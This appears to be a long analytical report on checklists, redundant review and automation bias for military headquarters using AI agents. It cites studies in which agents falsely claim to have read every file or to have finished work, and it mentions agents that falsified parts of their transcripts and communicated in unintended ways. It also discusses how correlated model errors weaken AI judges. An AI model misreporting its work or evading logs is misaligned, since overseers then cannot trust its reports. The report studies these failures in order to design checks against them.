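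All-or-nothing marking is harsh, but it suits a movement checklist because a convoy with perfect fuel calculations still cannot cross a bridge that is too weak. People often fall short of that standard too. The surgical teams completed all six steps for 57% of patients. The leaderboards compare agents only with one another, not with trained staff, so they do not show whether a tired captain would do better.

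### Reports of work that nobody did

An agent that reports a step it did not carry out threatens a checklist more directly than one that makes an ordinary mistake, carrying out every step but getting a wrong answer. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report as one that presents a task as complete when the log of the agent's actions does not support that.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens in reviews of documents and code. They gave agents running on twelve models a set of files to review and asked each agent to report how it had scoped the work. The tasks included auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set of files was small enough to fit in the model's context window, and nobody had broken any tools or hidden any files.

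In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The test was lenient, because a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose the gaps they left.

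The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. When an agent had seen all the lines that revealed a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time. The agents were fairly good at judging what they read, and many of the misses came from material they had not read. An officer who relied on the claim of a complete review would have no reason to check that material.

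These rates probably overstate the problem for short checklists. Smyth and colleagues made their tasks long and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. A movement checklist with a dozen items is much easier to finish than those tasks. Mission analysis, where an agent must read a division's order and all its annexes, is closer to what they tested.

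Some false reports are harder to recognise because the agent did most of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes to a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the user had not received it. In 56 other claims, agents inferred that something worked from a narrower check. One told the user that a program would start normally, although its test had never run the program's actual services. A military equivalent would be to report that a company can reach the artillery by radio because someone has loaded the right frequencies.

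Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the habit comes from training. If a model is graded only on its final report, a convincing claim of completion scores as well as the work itself and takes less effort. Ontario's hospitals had a similar incentive, because the province published how often they used the checklist but not how carefully. OpenAI said it had reduced false claims in an earlier model, o3, by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models in the test, released later, gave a misleading account in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

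### Procedures that software enforces

One reason to give agents the checklist is that software does not get tired or bored. Agents do still skip lines, as the unread files show, but an ordinary computer program can detect what they skipped. Smyth and colleagues used the log of each agent's commands to calculate which files it had opened, without using an AI model to judge. A headquarters could use the same calculation to reject a report of "order reviewed" until the agent had opened every annex. That would not prove that the agent had read each annex properly, since in 18% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

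A program can also stop an action before it happens. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turns the enforceable parts of customer-service policies from tau-bench into 45 rules written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. An AI tool drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. When an agent tries to change a customer's record, the program tests the request against the live database and the case history, so the agent can't get past a rule by reporting that it has met the conditions.

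*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes checks that apply when an agent tries to write data, using a test that separates tools for reading from tools for changing records. A headquarters could use the same distinction, letting its agents search freely but requiring them to pass a check before they send an order or change the status of a route.

For the bridge, the gate could hold the movement order until an engineer, using an account the agent could not access, entered a weight limit from a survey less than 30 days old. An agent with only the old report could not get past this item, so someone would have to inspect the bridge. The radiation check that Raaberg proposed after Minot follows the same principle. The telephone version of tau-bench already includes tasks of this kind, in which only the customer can take some of the required actions and the agent has to get the customer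 to take them.

The main argument for such gates is logical. If the rule is right and the agent has no way around the gate, the forbidden action cannot happen, however confident the agent's report is. Both conditions can fail. The agents in the Hugging Face incident found ways to communicate that OpenAI had not intended, and some falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a gate that relied on a log they could edit would have been little use. The experiments with *LEANGUARD* used simulated customer service, where much of the policy consists of facts in a database. They show that people can turn a written policy into working rules, but not how much of an army's standard operating procedure could be converted in the same way.

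Dates, weights, serial numbers and signatures should translate well into software checks, but other items will not. Before the first cut, the surgical checklist has the surgeon tell the team about any critical or unexpected steps. Software can record that this conversation took place and who attended, but not whether the surgeon mentioned the right danger. An engineer could also get around the bridge rule by copying the limit from the old report and typing today's date. That entry would pass the software check, and the same thing may have happened in Ontario.

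Gates can also stop work that should go ahead. Two of *LEANGUARD*'s rules are stricter than the policies they came from, so they can block actions that the policies allow. An airline customer can wait while someone resolves the problem, but a brigade under fire may need to use a bridge that nobody has surveyed for 31 days. Its commander therefore needs a way to override the rule and record who made the decision. If officers override it whenever a survey is late, they will create the kind of practical drift seen at Minot, though the software can at least count the overrides and show them to an inspector.

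## When does a second checker catch what the first missed?

Software can enforce a rule about the date of a survey, but many errors in a plan break no written rule. A headquarters relies on redundancy to catch those errors, hoping that a lawyer or an operations officer will notice what an analyst overlooked. How much the second reviewer adds depends on that reviewer's skill and on whether the reviewer and the analyst tend to miss the same things.

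### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a staff's plans contain 100 errors and three reviewers check them in turn. Each reviewer catches 80% of the remaining errors, and their misses are independent. On average, the first reviewer leaves 20 errors, the second leaves 4 and the third leaves 0.8, so less than 1% of the errors get past all three.

Now suppose that all three reviewers miss 30 of the 100 errors because those errors come from a source they all trust, such as the old bridge report. They check the other 70 as before and miss 0.56, so about 30.6 errors remain. A fourth reviewer who trusts the same source would only cut that to 30.1, whereas in the first case a fourth reviewer would cut the remaining errors from 0.8 to 0.16.

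In general, take N errors, of which a share s is hidden from everyone, and k checkers who each catch a share c of the rest. The number left is

N × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)ᵏ]

More checkers shrink the second term in the brackets and do nothing to the first, so the total never falls below N × s.

Hidden errors of this kind produce common-cause failure, as the wrong schedule did at Minot. Testing the reviewers one at a time will not reveal the problem. If 10 of the 100 errors are hidden and each reviewer still catches 80 of the 100, their individual records look the same as in the first case, but together they miss about 10 errors instead of 0.8.

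*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures that share an external cause from cascading failures, where one failure causes the next. If an analyst and a lawyer in a headquarters each look up a building and find the same wrong entry, the cause is external to both. If the analyst mislabels the building and the lawyer accepts the label on review, the error has cascaded. Giving the lawyer a different database helps with the shared wrong entry, but to catch the analyst's mislabelling, the lawyer may only need to look up the building before reading the analyst's description.

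### Sagan's argument and the replies

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan, who had earlier studied near-misses in the nuclear forces, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. Extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* describe three ways this could happen.

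Sagan's first mechanism is common-mode error, when an added component makes all the others fail. A second jet engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are destructive. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing on a flight, which is unrealistically high, the chance of losing the aircraft would be 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. Boeing did a similar analysis with real failure rates before giving the 777 two engines.

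A recruit to the guard force who works for the terrorists is the equivalent of the burning engine. On a planning staff, the equivalent might be a reviewing agent that can edit the shared target file, because a mistaken correction would reach every other reviewer. An agent that can only read the file and raise objections cannot do this kind of damage.

The second mechanism is social shirking, the tendency to work less carefully when someone else is also responsible. It affects people but not engines, because people know when they have a backup. The tow driver at Minot who did not look at the payload had reason to think others already had.

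The third is overcompensation, or taking more risk because a backup exists. Sagan's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986. Two O-rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster, warned the night before the launch that cold weather might keep the first ring from sealing. Four senior Thiokol managers supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold affected both rings. Other accounts give more weight to pressure to launch or to NASA's habit of accepting known defects, but the managers' reliance on a backup with the same weakness is hard to dismiss as a factor. A headquarters would overcompensate if it approved more targets per hour because an agent had already reviewed them.

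Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's work and warned that hurried hiring can mean tired guards, shorter training and weaker background checks. But Bunn pointed out that Sagan had shown only that extra guards might do harm, and that they might also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. It could also put two guards on every critical task, so that no traitor would be alone there.

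Much of the disagreement depends on how much guards are assumed to shirk as their number grows. In Sagan's illustration, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. The force does best with two guards, at 84%, and is useless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force then peaks at about 92%, with five guards, and declines slowly. If the reduction is only 5%, the force soon approaches 100%. Nobody had data to choose between these assumptions, and Bunn recommended collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already staged.

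*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation, which supported only part of his argument. An earlier conference version gives the details. The simulated sites started with eight guards and needed ten, and officials kept hiring until they felt secure. Supervisors could properly control only ten guards, and infiltration became more likely beyond that number. Security improved at first, then fell before it reached the target, and officials responded by hiring still more guards. Shirking alone wasted money without making security worse, although it magnified the damage from infiltration. Overcompensation alone did not backfire either, but it led officials to open more risky sites until the system was easy to upset.

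The result for shirking depends on Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that no guard falls below 55% effectiveness. In Sagan's illustration, effectiveness falls to zero, and shirking alone is enough to ruin the force. The simulation's more useful finding is its remedy, which was to increase supervision along with the number of guards. Security then reached its target and stayed there. A headquarters can add reviewing agents much faster than it can find people to supervise them.

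### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and goes with the majority. Software engineers once hoped this would make programs reliable, because if the versions failed independently, a two-out-of-three vote would almost always be right.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), used a military problem to test whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results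 with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed at once. Independent failures would be expected to produce about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. Several students checked whether the angle between the points was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The students hadn't copied from one another, and programs from both universities shared the faults. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's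 program shared several faults with other people's.

Knight and Leveson's result concerned one small program. It meant that a vote might be less reliable than the theory predicted, and they did not conclude that the method was useless. The result does show that separate people can make the same mistake because the problem itself makes that mistake likely. Three officers who estimate a brigade's crossing time without conferring might all forget that the tanks have to slow down on the approach road.

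In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five companies. Shape of Code reports that the agents produced 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 of which passed the entry test. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been 6 joint failures in a million cases among the Pascal programs, 57 among the Python programs and 6 among the Rust programs. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. The similar counts suggest that the same few hundred cases caused programs to fail in all three languages.

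The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' had, partly because they failed less often in general and each comparison included fewer of them. The experiment therefore does not show that a team of agents is worse than a team of students. But multiplying the agents' low failure rates together would have underestimated joint failures about seventyfold for the Pascal and Rust programs.

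A headquarters cannot easily confirm through testing that its checks are independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot establish independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Joint failures would be too rare to count in any practical test.

### Language models that share mistakes

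Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so there is reason to expect shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. People would likely exceed that chance rate too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A greater worry is that the more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

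Shared errors also distort a model's judgement of other models. A model that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found that each model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked down their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

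*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers scored with an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models received higher marks the more their mistakes resembled the judge's, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and it cannot prove that similarity caused the higher marks. Still, an agent that reviews another agent's plan may well approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

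Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The estimate uses a standard formula from survey statistics, in which k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

independent judges. A correlation of 0 makes nine judges worth nine, and a correlation of 1 makes them worth one. Kohli measured 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

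When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of the counted errors are matters of opinion, because the sentences were often ambiguous and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A staff officer should still be wary when all the models agree.

Kohli also estimated that human panels are about twice as independent as the models. This probably overstates human independence, because Kohli drew each simulated human vote separately from the pool of answers to a question, which removes any habits that particular people share. Knight and Leveson found such shared habits among their students.

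Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. When one was wrong, another was wrong about 60% of the time. The three were worth 1.4 independent judges by the formula Kohli used. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

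By this rough estimate, asking ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini about the same document on GenAI.mil may provide less evidence than two independent opinions would. The figure comes from judging answers rather than planning river crossings, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it measures the amount of independent evidence and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

### Two people watching one machine

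A human second checker can have the same problem if both people depend on one machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). They looked for errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the automation does not flag it, and errors of commission, where people follow a wrong automated instruction despite contradictory information. Crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission.

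The same researchers also ran two studies with students and professional pilots. Automation bias again persisted in crews, despite improved displays and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing. This time training did reduce students' errors of omission, so the evidence on training is inconsistent. The finding that a second person adds little is more consistent.

These results seem to conflict with the evidence from carriers, where extra listeners on the radio net made landings safer. One likely reason is that carrier listeners can compare a setting with their own knowledge of the routine, while two people waiting for the same warning light will both miss a problem that does not trigger it. Shirking may also have contributed, because each crew member could expect the other to be watching. Either explanation is a reason not to simply seat a second officer beside the first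 at the same screen.

### Three cells and one database

Suppose the invented brigade wants to destroy a building in the town across the river. The database lists it as an enemy ammunition warehouse, but it became a clinic in the spring. The intelligence cell asks a language model what the building is, the operations cell asks which weapon would destroy it, and the lawyers ask whether it is on the list of protected sites. The model answers all three questions from the database, and its answers would be correct if the building were still a warehouse.

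The file now contains approvals from three professions, each of which used its own expertise to answer a different question. The lawyers might well have objected if the weapon was too large for a building near houses, and the operations officers might have noticed that it was out of range. But all three cells relied on the same entry for the building's identity, so their approvals amounted to one check of that identity, or none if nobody had confirmed the entry since the spring. Press reports have blamed outdated information of this sort for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

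The case is hypothetical, but sharing information is one of the main purposes of a system like Maven. Sharing is also useful, since a common picture might have saved the helicopters over northern Iraq. A headquarters therefore needs a common picture to coordinate its work and at least one separate way to check the facts that would do the most harm if wrong.

A shared model creates a different weakness from a shared database. The database might correctly list a building as a clinic while the model misidentifies it as the warehouse next door. Asking the same model again, with the question worded as another profession would ask it, may well produce the same error.

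| Arrangement | The database wrongly lists a warehouse | The model misreads a correct entry |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one database | All three cells probably miss it | All three cells may miss it |
| Different models, one database | All three cells probably miss it | Another model may catch it |
| One model, separate databases | A cell can catch it if another database is correct and someone compares them | The model may repeat the mistake |
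| People working from raw sources | They can catch it if they have recent images or reports | They can catch it if they examine that building |

### Different models, separate data and people

Using different models is the easiest change, and the gain depends on how different they are. Hossain and colleagues found that their leading models shared few errors with small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Adding five of these small models to six leading ones raised the panel's value from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. More independent evidence helps less when much of it comes from poor judges, however, and on the main test the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a harder safety test, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

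A headquarters could instead use the second model to raise an alarm, with a person looking into every disagreement. The averages from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the work involved. In 1,000 judgements, a leading model makes about 80 errors. A second leading model would disagree with it about 65 times, and those disagreements would include 32 of the errors. A small open-weight model would disagree about 350 times, and those disagreements would include about 44 of the errors. With the small model, staff would have to examine more than five times as many alarms to find 12 more errors, and 36 errors would still raise no alarm. The extra work might be worthwhile for a dozen targets that could be hospitals, but hardly for every line of a supply request.

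None of these models would find the clinic if they all read the same incorrect entry, so separate data would help more than separate models. The second source could be a humanitarian organisation's list of medical sites, last week's drone video or a report from a patrol, as long as its information doesn't come from the first source. The whiteboard at Minot was not independent, because its notes came from the faulty slides. Two databases that import the same list every night are not independent either.

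Someone or something must also compare the sources. Ordinary software can do this well by holding back a target when two databases disagree about what it is. But separate databases will often disagree for trivial reasons, such as a misspelt street or coordinates a few metres apart. Staff who dismiss a hundred such conflicts a day may also dismiss the one that shows the target is a clinic.

A human cell working from raw sources can notice things that nobody thought to put in a database, such as ambulances parked outside a warehouse. To be independent, its members should see only the location at first and write down what they think is there before they read the model's description. They should also have the authority to ask for a new image. People share blind spots with one another, and perhaps with the models, which learned from what people wrote. Kohli considers it an open question whether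 panels of people and models can recover the missing independence. But a person looking at a recent photograph does not depend on the old database entry.

Such a cell is slow, so in a large campaign it could examine only some of the targets. It could examine all those where a mistake would be worst, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors all the other checks miss. The sample would reveal a common error much sooner than a rare one. If the cell found no errors in 300 random targets, it could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 1%. At the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, a 1% error rate would still mean more than three wrong targets a day.

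The cell would also look wasteful on an organisation chart. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, quote the former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld: "A person performing a redundant task is not contributing to our defense." They reply that the word "redundancy" covers several things. Identical units can back one another up, as parallel communication lines do when only one message has to get through. Units can also do the same job by different means, as bombers, submarines and land-based missiles do in nuclear deterrence. Three copies of one agent are like the parallel lines and help if a server fails. Analysts who look at photographs while an agent searches the database are more like the nuclear forces, because a fault that defeats one method may leave the other intact. A commander who has to cut posts should therefore check what each reviewer looks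 at before deciding that two of them do the same work.

Exercises with planted errors could test whether the cells are independent. The organisers would put one false entry in the shared database and make the correct information available in a drone video, which any cell could request before approving the target.

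## Do trained people keep checking a machine that is usually right?

Staff who know that an exercise contains planted errors will probably look for them. In ordinary work, a reviewer may approve hundreds of correct drafts in a row while other jobs wait, without knowing when a wrong one will come. Psychologists have studied this situation for decades in cockpits, control rooms and X-ray screening, and more recently among soldiers and people using language models.

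### Why people stop looking

Before the research on two-person crews, Skitka's team tested 80 students for automation bias on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The students with only their instruments responded far more reliably than those who also had the aid (Aviation Today, 2000).

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that people monitor a machine poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do in most operations centres. The problem affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not fix it.

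Users of AI agents interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also said they checked less when they were rushed or the stakes seemed low. Some did this on purpose, while others didn't notice at the time. Skipping checks on unimportant work is often sensible, but in a headquarters, an important plan can end up including a fuel estimate that nobody checked because it seemed minor.

Rare errors are hard to catch even without a machine giving advice. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

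Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from their surroundings about as well. The main change is in how much evidence people want before they say "yes". They may also stop searching sooner. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

The effect may not carry over fully to staff work. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect, even among novices, in a task that seems to have been fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues also cite several studies in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, and a staff officer who approves a plan may never find out.

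### One error in 20, then one in 1,000

Suppose a reviewer in the invented brigade reads 100 agent outputs a day for 200 days, or 20,000 outputs. At first one output in 20 is wrong. A better model then cuts that to one in 1,000. The miss rates below are assumptions chosen to fit the range that Caruso and colleagues report for laboratory searches. The reviewer also wrongly questions 2% of the correct outputs.

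| | One error in 20 | One error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 20,000 outputs | 1,000 | 20 |
| How often an error arrives | Five a day | One every ten days |
| Share of errors missed | 10% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 900 | 12 |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 8 |
| Correct outputs questioned | 380 | About 400 |
| Share of objections that are right | 70% | 3% |

The brigade is much safer with the better model, even though the reviewer has become worse at catching errors. Even if the reviewer stopped reading altogether, 20 errors would get through instead of 100. Falling vigilance is therefore a poor reason to keep a less accurate tool.

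It is a good reason not to count on the reviewer. A commander who assumed the reviewer still caught 90% of errors would expect two to get through, but the real number is eight. The last row of the table suggests why the reviewer's standards change. If 97 of every 100 objections are mistaken, and each one takes up a colleague's time, a reasonable person will object less often.

The improvement could also disappear if the brigade used the faster software to produce more outputs. With 250,000 outputs instead of 20,000 and the same miss rate, the number of errors that get through would return to 100. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because better models are likely to eliminate the obvious ones first.

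### Answering for the result

Armed forces make a named person answer for a decision partly so that the person will take care over it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this idea on students in a simulated flight task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An officer who answers mainly for the number of targets processed has a different incentive.

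The result was weaker with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told "glass-cockpit" pilots, who fly with computerised displays, that they would be accountable, and this made no significant difference. Whether the pilots themselves reported feeling accountable did make a difference. But careful people may be more likely to say that they feel responsible, so this does not show that a commander can create the feeling. Pilots already answer for their flying every day, so an extra reminder may add little. The same could be true of an officer who already signs for every strike.

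Making corrections easier may work better than requiring another signature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. A headquarters that requires one click to approve a suggestion but a written explanation to reject it may therefore discourage staff from correcting errors.

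### Training people on failures

The military could let people see the machine fail before they depend on it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the system fail to raise alarms, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

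Trainees who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarms afterwards and overlooked fewer problems. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the other trainees did, and followed wrong ones just as often. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses did check diagnoses more, though still not fully. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. These small experiments suggest that an officer who has watched an agent invent a unit's name will check names, but may still not notice a missing task.

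Lectures about the risk appear to work less well. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who had unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it did not give full protection. Errors were also far more common in this trial than they would be in any tool that a staff kept using.

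Evidence attached to a wrong answer can make it more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then decide again after seeing an AI assistant's answer with its sources. The assistant raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 right ones.

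When the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the assistant's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if a source did seem to support it. The numbers are small, but they are directly relevant to the brigade's bridge. If the agent cites the old report for its weight limit, an officer who checks the report will find the same limit there and be reassured.

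A warning about a particular case seems to help more than general caution. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 AI-trained physicians with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in half the cases. One group saw the model's usual accuracy, plus a traffic light for each case that combined ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these aids. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Since models tend to share mistakes, some wrong answers will get a green light, which could make physicians less likely to question them.

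### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

None of those experiments involved military personnel, who might be more careful because of their training or the stakes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, began with civilians, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each person made ten identifications under time limits, usually with advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and a chance to change the answer.

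People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore make people more reliant on AI than none at all. This matters for a force whose members have built hundreds of thousands of agents, many presumably after a short introduction. But the survey compared different people, so it does not show how a course would change any one person's reliance on AI. The AI's advice was also randomly right or wrong, so changing an answer was sometimes correct.

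Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the civilian survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

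This is encouraging, but training is only one possible reason for it. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022. The cadets also did much better in practice, getting 77% correct against 52% for the civilians, which is barely better than chance. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but not for every other difference between volunteer cadets and the public.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis includes 516, close to that total, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to change anything.

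The largest military experiment found aversion too. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026; abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting aid. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky says that the team found no automation bias and that critics of military AI often assume it without evidence.

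That criticism is fair, but the experiment compared trust in two sources and did not measure how often people caught a wrong recommendation. When participants received more detailed information, the gap in trust between human and machine disappeared. The abstract describes this as more thoughtful evaluation, which may be right. But the dermatologists also became more willing to accept advice when they saw supporting evidence, even when the advice was wrong.

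Other military research also suggests that people are cautious about AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when humans kept some control and it was used for non-lethal purposes. The Australian Army Research Centre watched people make decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations and concluded that they might give no weight to data from an AI aid.

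So soldiers do not automatically obey a new machine. But a cadet who judges ten aircraft in twelve minutes has no time to get used to the machine being right. These experiments most resemble a unit's first day with a tool, so they do not address the worry that automation bias will develop after months of use.

### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems have a longer record. The Army's ground-based Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, used on cruisers and destroyers, can track aircraft and missiles, classify which are threats and fire automatically. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, and say the practice of leaving Patriot on its automated settings contributed to it.

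The British inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications link that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

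According to the Defense Science Board's 2005 review of Patriot, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, many of them in view of several Patriot units. With so many flights, even a tiny chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft was likely to produce an accident. The board thought Patriot's automatic style of operation suited a heavy missile attack, which most crews did not face, and recommended giving operators more control.

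John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot accidents for years, blamed training and crew management as well as software. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that crews placed unwarranted trust in the automation because they had rehearsed console routines without gaining the expertise to judge what the console showed. The Army also moved people to new posts before they could become experts. His account casts serious doubt on the idea that drills can make up for automation bias, because the Patriot crews were well drilled and their drills had taught them to fire.

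Aegis crews work differently, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). A ship's captain decides in advance which automatic responses to allow in a given situation, and the crew tests and rehearses those settings. People normally decide whether to fire, and fully automatic fire is for attacks too fast or too large for them to handle.

In 1988 the US Navy's Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected this. The Navy's inquiry went less far, finding that the system's data correctly showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members under stress believed it was descending towards them. Trusting the machine more would have saved the airliner, so the error was the opposite of the one in the Tornado case. After 1988 the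 Navy funded a long research programme on how teams make decisions under stress and used it to change their training.

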